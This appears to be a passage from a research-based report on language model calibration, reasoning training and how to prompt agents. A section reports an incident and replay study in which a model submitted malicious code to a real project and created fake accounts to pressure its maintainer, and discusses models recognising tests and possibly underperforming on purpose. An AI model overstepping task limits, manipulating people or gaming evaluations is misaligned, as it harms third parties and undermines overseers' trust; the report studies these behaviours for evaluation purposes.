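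Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why training on prediction has the opposite effect. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60% would reduce its training loss (from 0.696 to 0.673 per question, if there are only two possible answers). Pre-training should find easy improvements like this, provided the model can predict before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. Parts of this argument have formal proofs, and the researchers present the rest as a conjecture.

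They tested it on open questions, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, including very small ones. Post-trained models were often overconfident. In the clearest comparison, between three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and an instruction-tuned version were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimization.

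Even base models were less well calibrated when they wrote out their reasoning. This fits the argument, because a model usually can't predict the answer to a hard sum before working it out. On school mathematics problems, the base models became underconfident, in that their most common answer was almost always right but a large share of their sampled answers often differed from it. Probabilities are therefore a good guide to a base model's confidence when it answers briefly and directly, but a worse one after it has reasoned or been through preference training.

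### Asking for a number

The alternative is to ask. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models for an answer and the probability that it was correct. They compared this with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed, since most of these models' developers did not reveal token probabilities. In a third method, the model gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable one. These are the calibration errors:

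| Model and test | Share of ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ (science exams) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

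GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated on every test. When Claude 1 gave one guess, its stated confidence was better calibrated only on TriviaQA. Asking for four guesses helped greatly on the two harder tests, much as people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

The timing of the question also matters. ChatGPT's error on TriviaQA was 0.068 when it gave one guess and its confidence together, but 0.131 when the researchers asked for the confidence in a second message, as an examiner would. Having the model reason before answering didn't help either.

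One plausible reason a stated number survives post-training better than the probabilities do is that the number is a separate prediction about the answer, so a reward for choosing the best answer doesn't directly push it up. The reward might still do so indirectly if raters like a confident tone. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that the pre-trained model already contains a signal of confidence, and that calibration training mainly improves how the model puts it into words. After that training, most of the model's errors came with low confidence.

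A confidence measure can be better calibrated and still be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate the models would be if they answered only the questions they were most confident about. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-70B's chat version did better on this measure when its confidence was estimated from sampled answers (0.865) than when it stated its confidence (0.793), although the stated confidence had less than half the calibration error. A tester deciding which answers to check by hand might prefer the sampling method.

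Newer models differ widely. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $y_i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

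The score is the average penalty per answer, so lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence should score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

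Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, but this doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, because the Brier score also penalises uncertainty. Flash-Lite's result is stronger evidence of bad calibration, since no perfectly calibrated model can average above 0.25.

The best models were slightly underconfident on questions nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They stated 25% confidence, as a pure guesser should, but were right more often than that.

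Calibration on one task is a poor guide to calibration on another. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tests models as agents that answer questions, the same model stated 90–100% confidence for almost every answer, and models that confident were right far less often than that. Even on the portraits, GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence in any one answer was a weak sign of whether it was right, since the model was only 8.5 percentage points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

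### Marking its own work

An examiner can also show a model an answer and ask whether it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues had their base models answer a question, then showed them the answer as a "proposed answer" and measured the probability they gave to "true" rather than "false". Without examples in the prompt, this probability was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

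Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially for short answers. This resembles Tian and colleagues' result with four guesses, since in both cases the model's context includes rival answers. The models judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models, which makes sense because a model often assigns high probability to its own mistakes.

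These base models could mark their own work before any post-training, as long as the prompt showed them the format. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, extend this to questions without a single right answer. They used examples to get Qwen3-4B-Base to answer a request and predict how GPT-5.4 would grade the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An agreement score of 1 means that every prediction matched the judge's grade. Without further training, the base model scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks.

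They then trained it on 160 examples in two alternating stages. In the first, reinforcement learning rewarded good answers and accurate predictions of the grades. In the second, the model learned the judge's actual grades, and only the tokens containing the grades counted towards the loss. Agreement rose on three benchmarks, from 0.70 to 0.75, from 0.52 to 0.61 and from 0.50 to 0.61, and the answers were about as good as before or slightly better.

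Such a small amount of training looks more like eliciting an existing skill than teaching a new one. The starting scores are well above random guessing, but judges mostly give middling grades, so a model that always predicted middling grades would also beat random guessing. Predicting a judge's grades is also different from identifying correct answers, since a judge model, like a human rater, may rate a pleasant wrong answer above a correct one.

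### When the examiner objects

Follow-up challenges such as "Are you sure?" are harder to interpret. A model might change its answer because it found a mistake, or because training on human ratings (RLHF) taught it to give in. If raters preferred replies that accepted a user's correction, RLHF would have rewarded giving in whether or not the user was right.

A made-up example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a challenge makes it drop 20% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that half of the dropped wrong answers become right. Accuracy after the challenge is then

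$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 = 0.635$$

The challenge lowered accuracy from 70% to 63.5%, even though wrong answers were much more likely to change than right ones. But 79% of the unchanged answers were right. In a case like this, the tester should keep the first answers and treat a change as a sign of doubt.

The tester also has to challenge right and wrong answers equally often. If the tester objects only to mistakes, each objection reveals that the answer is wrong, and the model can improve its score just by changing it. A neutral request to list other possible answers avoids most of this problem, because it makes the model reconsider without suggesting that the first answer was wrong.

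### Judgement when asked, conduct during a task

A model can also answer an examiner correctly and then act as if it had answered differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as simulated. No real-world harm resulted.

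Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident to see whether better information would have stopped it. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers took such a summary from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With each version, they let the model continue the task in some runs, using simulated tools so that nothing reached the internet. In other runs, they instead asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

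Once the researchers had added about four pieces of evidence that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 pieces of evidence. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

All the models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between the six models' answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models.

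Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training information to test this. Asking about harm may also produce some of the judgement it is meant to measure, because the question makes the model consider harm when the task alone may not. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that ended in an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

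These results concern the model's conduct rather than its capability. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm and could also carry on the attack. Questioning it showed that it could recognise the harm, but not what it would do.

### Automated investigators

Researchers can write only so many situations and questions by hand, so they increasingly have another model write them. Järviniemi and colleagues generated 100 cybersecurity scenarios automatically and ran them with Petri, a tool in which an auditor model (here Claude Opus 5) tests another model in a simulated setting. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never tried to.

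A fixed set of scenarios shows how often a behaviour occurs, at least in those scenarios. An investigator that keeps changing its questions until one gets an alarming answer can find behaviour that a fixed set would miss, but this doesn't show much about how common the behaviour is.

The researchers also asked each model afterwards what the exercise was for. Mythos 5 identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, though it had raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. It may have recognised the test without writing this down, or the question may have prompted the idea. Newer Anthropic models, which rarely or never tried to deliver the code, suspected such a test much more often. Their better results could therefore come from safer behaviour or from recognising the test. A model that recognises a capability test could similarly underperform on purpose.

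## What changed when models were trained to reason?

In 2022, language models tended to give the final answer straight away, so users who wanted a model to work through a problem usually had to prompt it to do so. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two techniques from that year. Jason Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, and the model then wrote out its own steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got models to produce a chain of thought without examples by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

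Both techniques supplied something that training had not. Developers now train models to reason in writing, so these prompts add less, and some of them lower scores.

### How a reward for answers produces reasoning

Although RLVR rewards only the final answer, it makes models reason at length. To see why, suppose a base model writes out its steps in 20% of its answers and is right in 70% of those, while its immediate answers are right 30% of the time. Written steps appear in 37% of its correct answers (0.14 out of 0.38). If each round of training makes the model imitate only its correct answers, it will write out its steps 37% of the time after one round, and 58%, 76% and 88% of the time after the next three. Overall accuracy rises from 38% to 65%, although the model hasn't improved at either way of answering.

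Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they favour written steps for the same reason. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to ten base models. Accuracy rose in all ten, and answers became notably longer in nine. The exception, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, already wrote out its solutions before reinforcement learning. The method needs some correct answers to reward, and it fails when the training problems are badly matched to what the base model can solve by trial and error.

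According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, from a base model using only reinforcement learning, with rewards for accuracy and for following a set format. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to reconsider earlier steps, often after writing "wait" or "alternatively". A system prompt told it to reason before answering, so training strengthened a behaviour that began as a response to an instruction.

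### When examples become a distraction

A model that writes good solutions can still copy a worse style from its prompt. Pushkin and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They gave each model one to 16 worked examples, which were either human-written solutions from the dataset or the model's own correct answers. The last two columns show the best result with each kind of example.

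| Model | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" | Dataset examples | Its own solutions as examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 77.7% |

Llama, a general-purpose model, gained 13 points from the dataset examples. When given only the question, it sometimes gave an answer first and then a justification. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with "16 liters", then worked out the correct answer of 15, but its final answer was still wrong.

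Mathstral, which its developer tuned for mathematical reasoning, lost almost 10 points. It lost almost nothing when the examples were its own solutions, so the damage probably came from the style of the dataset's solutions, not from the presence of examples. Qwen2.5 lost only one point with its best set, based on the 87.6% in the paper's table, though the paper's text gives a larger loss. All three models date from 2024, and Pushkin and colleagues attribute the newer habits to training on written solutions. So RLVR is not the only kind of training that makes examples redundant.

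Scoring can make examples seem much more helpful than they are. With one dataset example, the same Qwen2.5 solutions scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the dataset's format and 86.9% when the researchers had the model restate its final answer. With 16 examples, the first score rose to 81.1% because the examples had taught Qwen2.5 where to put the answer, while the second fell to 84.5%.

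Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found a related fault in widely used testing software. The prompt told models to put the final answer in a box, but the GSM8K script took the last number in the response. It therefore marked many correct answers wrong, especially when the prompt had no examples to show the expected format. Correcting the script moved the prompt without examples from worst to best.

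They then compared seven ways of choosing eight examples. Recent models usually did no better with examples than without them, and on the harder MATH benchmark almost every choice lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B, and very small ones such as LLaMA3.2-1B, still improved considerably. Every prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so these tests measured the effect of the examples, not of that instruction.

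Worked examples changed many of Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to GSM8K problems without making them better on average. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the model made almost the same number of mistakes with eight examples as with none. It missed 91 problems both times, another 92 only without examples, and another 91 only with them. Since the software always chose the most probable token, a model that ignored the examples would have made the same mistakes both times. These results are evidence against the researchers' conclusion that strong models mostly ignore worked examples, which they based partly on finding that replacing half of the text in the examples with "XXX" usually had little effect.

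DeepSeek gives users of R1 similar advice, which is to describe the problem directly and leave out examples.

Telling a model how to reason seems to matter little for accuracy too. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2025) prescribed four methods for solving puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. Phi-4 built a chain of deductions in 61% of its answers when told to, compared with 12% otherwise, but its accuracy stayed between 45% and 49% whichever method it used. For a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, accuracy was 63.4% with no prescribed method and 61–63% with one. At least one of the four methods led this model to the right answer in 90% of the puzzles, which the researchers take as a sign that choosing the right method for each puzzle could help. However, part of that figure comes from having four attempts at each puzzle.

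Asking a model to reason lowers its accuracy on some tasks. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on inferences that allow exceptions, such as concluding that Tweety flies because birds fly and Tweety is a bird. Among models that scored above 75% when they answered directly, a chain-of-thought prompt lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. The effect varied widely between models, and some of the drop may be chance, because this group includes only models with high direct scores.

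### Where examples still help

Cruz-Benito and Faro (2026), in *Qiskit QuantumKatas*, found that including examples in the prompt helped newer models modestly. They gave 16 models 350 programming tasks in Qiskit, a software library for quantum computing, and ran each model's code to see whether it worked. The table shows the average score across all models and the scores of the weakest and strongest models under each prompt.

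| Prompt | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions, no examples | 50.8% | 17.7% | 80.3% |
| Default instructions, no examples | 55.4% | 24.9% | 83.1% |
| Request for reasoning before the code | 56.3% | 31.4% | 79.7% |
| Default instructions, five examples | 57.8% | 32.3% | 82.6% |

Of the 16 models, 11 did best with a prompt that included examples, but the average gain over the default was small, at 2.4 points, and each model attempted each task only once per prompt. Weaker models in the table seem to gain more from examples. Five examples raised the lowest score by more than 7 points but barely changed the highest, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model, did best with none.

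This result probably differs from the ones on mathematics because the models are less familiar with Qiskit. The library changes often, and almost a third of all failures involved outdated import paths, undefined names or other structural errors. The examples came from introductory topics, so they revealed little about the harder algorithms, but they showed current conventions for writing Qiskit functions. A recent model can already lay out the solution to a school mathematics problem. Examples seem most useful when they contain information the model lacks, such as a file format, a library's conventions or the place where a grader looks for the answer.

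Asking for reasoning worked best for three models, two of which Cruz-Benito and Faro class as trained to reason. This may not mean that such models still need to be told to reason, because the default instructions demanded code with no explanations and the reasoning prompt removed that restriction. Removing it could by itself help a model that normally reasons in its reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower with the reasoning prompt than with its best alternative. Across all models, the reasoning prompt produced four times as many undefined names as the prompt with five examples, perhaps because models used names in the code that they had introduced only in the reasoning.

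### Instructions that shape training

Reinforcement learning also uses a prompt, and that prompt affects which answers the model tries and therefore which ones training can reward. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 mathematics problems, once without any instruction and five times, each with a different instruction. The five instructions told the model to think, plan, write code, recall relevant knowledge or use examples before answering. The last of these came with no examples, so the model could only invent them or do something else. Half of the reward was for a correct answer and half for putting the text between the right labels, except in the run without an instruction, where the reward was for accuracy only.

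| Instruction during training | Average accuracy on five tests | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 40.6% | 1,036 |
| None | 45.4% | 1,570 |
| Think | 47.0% | 1,039 |
| Plan | 45.6% | 962 |
| Write code | 46.6% | 919 |
| Recall knowledge | 44.0% | 1,078 |
| Use examples | 47.6% | 774 |

The differences in accuracy between the trained models are too small to rank the instructions. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so three more correct answers on it would raise a model's average by 2 points. The version trained without an instruction also did best on that test.

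The versions differed more clearly in behaviour. When another language model classified their answers, the version trained to write code showed far more code-based reasoning than the base model, while every other version showed less. The code version still sometimes solved a problem in words, then filled the space for code with a comment that no code was necessary. The version trained to use examples produced very few of them and reasoned similarly to the version trained to think. An instruction in training therefore influences what a model does, but the reward can favour different behaviour.

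The instruction can also make training fail. When the researchers trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B to plan, its score on MATH-500 fell from 49.4% to zero. The model had learned to produce the rewarded format but not to answer correctly.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues report that all five instructions worked better in training than as prompts for the base model. The averages support this, but one of the five tests, GPQA, is doubtful because the instructions probably never reached the base model. It scored exactly 24.24% without an instruction and with each of the five, and its average answer length was identical to two decimal places.

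A model's reasoning ability may be easiest to bring out with the instruction used in its training, as with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, which was trained under one fixed prompt.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If RLVR only made existing solutions more likely, a base model should be able to find the same solutions given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on mathematics, coding and image questions, mostly with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the models from before RLVR overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

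Training can make a model lose solutions because it concentrates probability on the more common approaches. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training moves that 2% to a more common approach that fails on this problem, the trained model may never solve it.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

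The comparison put the base model at a disadvantage. Yue and colleagues gave it no worked examples and used the same prompt as in reinforcement learning, and it often produced unformatted or nonsensical text. This makes the base model's lead more impressive when the models get many attempts, but it also means the trained model's lead on a single attempt partly reflects the base model's trouble with the prompt.

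#### Getting the same effect by sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a better way of drawing answers could replace the training. Their method makes probable solutions even more probable by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescaling:

$$p_{\text{power}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

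Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token separately, because it can favor a less likely opening that leads to a more likely complete solution. Suppose a solution to the school problem can start by halving 834 or by tripling it. Halving leads to one solution with probability 0.40, and tripling leads to three solutions with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the total probabilities of the two openings, 0.40 and 0.60, and halves only 31% of the time. Power sampling with $\alpha = 2$ squares the probability of each complete solution instead. Halving then has a weight of 0.16, against a combined 0.135 for the other three solutions, so the method halves 54% of the time.

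Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The software picks a random position in a draft $y$ and has the model rewrite everything after it, which gives a new version $y'$. It accepts the new version with probability

$$A = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current draft is $y$. It repeats this many times while building the answer block by block. The method needs no training, answer key or checker. Karan and Du report that it nearly matches reinforcement learning on MATH-500 and beats it on HumanEval, the coding benchmark, while keeping the answers more varied. All the rewriting makes it slow, although *Power-SMC* (2026) gets comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster with a different algorithm for the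 same distribution.

Power sampling did much less well on hard problems in a later test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making Qwen3-4B-Base behave like a version trained with reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, power sampling raised accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model scored 84.4%. On AIME, it gave no consistent gain. It also nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition and the share with no final answer, which rose from 12% to 22%. Karan and Du used other base models, including one with extra mathematical training, which may explain why their MATH-500 results were so much better.

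#### Which choices make the difference

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also had the base model write each answer while software compared the two models' most probable next tokens at every step. If these differed, the software used the trained model's choice. Otherwise the base model continued as usual. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

| Method on 120 AIME problems | Accuracy at one attempt |
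|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, answer starts with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The opening word recovered 35% of the gain from training, and the trained model's later choices recovered another 56%. This qualifies Wang and colleagues' result on MATH-500, where the opening accounted for almost the whole gain. The problems here are harder, and Wang and colleagues swapped openings longer than one word.

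The study also shows a limit of prompting. The trained model writes "Wait" about six times per answer, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points more than halved its accuracy. Three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary wording changes. The trained model seems to have learned when a check or a different phrase is useful, and no fixed rule in the study reproduced that.

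With more attempts, the mixture of the two models did best:

| Qwen3-4B on AIME | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the trained model's choices | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's advantage disappears at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the mixture still benefits from the trained model's choices at that point, so the trained model's own pass@256 understates what it has learned. The mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly isn't. Guessing may also contribute to these results, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time, which favours models that vary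 their answers more.

#### Strong and weak starting points

How much reinforcement learning adds depends on what the base model could already do. Some researchers found that models improve at mathematics after reinforcement learning on a single problem, or with rewards unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Such training can hardly teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) points out that most of these findings come from Qwen models on mathematical tasks, and tests other combinations of models and tasks. Many of the results appeared only where the base model was already strong at the task, as measured by pass@k, while ordinary reinforcement learning with correct rewards worked more widely. Studies of Qwen on mathematics are therefore a poor basis for general claims about what reinforcement learning can do.

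Other researchers argue that reinforcement learning can add new skills. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues this for prolonged training, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues it for training on a planned sequence of problems. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* also supports this view, since its trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that larger training runs and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they found.

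The two sides may be describing the same change at different scales. If a base model gets each step of a ten-step task right 10% of the time, it will complete the whole task about once in 10 billion attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will complete the task 35% of the time. The base model could sometimes get each step right, but no realistic number of attempts would have shown that it could do the whole task, so someone testing what the model can do would see a new ability after training.

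For short mathematics problems and small models, the evidence favours the view that RLVR mostly makes models more reliable at what they could already do. The evidence is a much weaker guide to long tasks, where a model can succeed only if it is reliable at each step.

### Gains measured from a weak baseline

Any estimate of what training adds also depends on how well the researchers prompted the base model. If $s_{\text{trained}}$ is the trained model's score, $s_{\text{tested}}$ is the base model's score in the comparison, and $s_{\text{best}}$ is its score with a good prompt, then

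$$s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{tested}} = (s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{best}}) + (s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{tested}})$$

The last term is the score lost to a bad prompt, which a careless comparison counts as a gain from training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo, the gain on MATH-500 is 20 points if the base model and the trained model are both given the better of the two prompts. It would look like 44 points if only the base model were given the worse one.

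The best prompt also differs between base models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested several with and without a template, the fixed text that researchers put around a question to make it look like part of a conversation. Qwen2.5 models worked best without a template, and answered every question that way. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one, which suggests that it had seen little text in question-and-answer form. A template that helps DeepSeek's model can therefore lower Qwen2.5's score before training, and training with that template may partly just recover that loss.

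A very low score before training is a warning sign, because a better prompt alone might raise it. Taveekitworachai and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B at 5.0% on MATH-500 before training and at most 9.6% after it. Wang and colleagues had got 19% from the same base model with four worked examples in the prompt. If training had raised the score from 5% to 19%, the score would have almost quadrupled without exceeding what the base model achieved with those examples.

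Weak baselines can make new prompting methods look better in the same way. When Pushkin and colleagues gave Mathstral one of its own solutions as an example, it scored 81.6%, about 9 points more than with an example from the dataset. It scored 83.8% with no example, but a paper that compared only the first two methods could report a clear improvement. Mathstral's developer had published a score of 77.1%, using worked examples, so a new method that reached 80% would have looked like progress. Part of the gap between 77.1% and 83.8% may come from other details of the test, because Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce the published score.

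## How should a task be put to a model trained as an agent?

Unlike most short mathematics problems, a request to repair software rarely contains everything a model needs. The person asking knows things that aren't in the code, such as which behaviour is wrong, which files the agent may change and when the work is good enough. Training on long tasks can teach a model to find its own method, but the user still has to supply these facts.

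### What the reward strengthens

In Chang and colleagues' playlist task, the agent got one score for the whole episode, and nobody graded the individual tool calls. As with written reasoning under RLVR, this training strengthens whatever habits are more common in episodes that end well, including habits nobody asked for.

Let $z$ be 1 if an episode contains some habit and 0 if it doesn't, and let $r$ be the reward. If training copied episodes in proportion to their reward, the share of episodes with the habit would change by

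$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(z, r)}{\bar{r}}$$

Suppose an agent reads the test file before starting in 20% of its episodes, and succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the rest. The average reward is 0.44, and the covariance between reading the file first and reward is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives an increase of about 7 points, so the share of episodes in which the agent reads the file first rises to 27%. The increase is the same whether the agent reads the tests to learn what the user wants or to look for a loophole.

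This formula is one half of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to features inside a model during reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. Training moved features in the direction of their initial correlation with the reward, though by different amounts. The problems were short, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't show how it applies over hundreds of tool calls.

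Training can also change how an agent works in ways its user wouldn't guess. *SciLENS* (2026) describes a scientific research agent trained with a reward that combined several rubric scores. Over 1,200 training steps, the reward rose steadily and then levelled off. The number of tool calls started at about 48 per episode, dipped, rose as the agent explored more, and fell as it became more efficient. A user who told this agent how many searches to make could easily prescribe a worse method than the one it had learned.

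So the user of an agent has more reason to describe the end state than the method. Exact wording should also matter less if training presented tasks in many different wordings. It can still matter if the model was trained under a single prompt, as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo was. Eric Provencher, who works with developers at OpenAI, thinks that "overly specific guidance can now hinder results where it previously helped", according to *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026), a news summary.

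Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. For example, "Back up the database before you change it" is a requirement as well as a step, because an agent that reached the right end state without a backup would have done the job badly.

### A coding request, rewritten

Suppose a library's software charges too much for some overdue books. A user of a chat model might paste in a function and write:

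> You are an expert Python developer. This function works out overdue fines, but it sometimes charges for one day too many. Think step by step and show me a corrected version.

An agent that can open and run the library's code could get this instead:

> Goal: Some borrowers pay for an extra day when their book is overdue on the night the clocks go back. Find the cause and fix it. A fine should depend only on the number of calendar days a book is late.
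>
> Done when: All existing tests pass. New tests cover both clock changes, and the autumn one fails on the old code. For the loans in sample_loans.csv, fines change only if the book was overdue on the night the clocks went back.
>
> Code and tools: The code is in the folder "fines". Our team owns it, so merge any duplicated code you find. Another team owns "payments". You can run Python and the tests.
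>
> Permissions: You may edit anything in "fines" except existing tests. Don't change "payments", connect to the live database or deploy anything.
>
> Stopping: Keep working until every condition above holds. If a command times out, find another way to run it. Stop and ask only if the fix needs a change to "payments".
>
> Report: Explain the cause, list the files you changed and the tests you ran, and mention anything you are unsure about.

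The goal gives a rule that covers cases nobody has listed. It leaves out the cause of the error because the agent can find that itself. The old code probably counts hours and divides by 24, so a night with an extra hour rounds up to an extra day.

The success criteria give the agent a check to run, so it can catch a failed fix before anyone reads it. The condition about sample_loans.csv guards against a repair that corrects the October fines but breaks others. Criteria can also stop an agent from doing too much. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, written mainly around GPT-6 Astra, warns that this model may test small changes more broadly than necessary, and suggests telling it to run further tests only when there is a reason.

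The line about ownership addresses a problem described in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model released in November 2026. If an agent duplicates existing code instead of merging it, or reports nearby problems without fixing them, Anthropic recommends telling it who owns the code. A contractor who didn't know whose code it was might sensibly do the same, and the files don't show who owns it.

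Permissions tell an agent which of the actions available to it are allowed. OpenAI's suggested text for Astra lets the model proceed on its own unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible, and has it ask for approval only when there is a finished result to review. Some experimental evidence suggests that explicit limits work. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, an outright prohibition made Mythos 5 attack far less often, though this was one model in one unusual situation. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is far too many to rely on a prohibition alone when the rule matters. Such rules should also be enforced by restricting access, for example by not giving the agent the password to a live database it must never touch.

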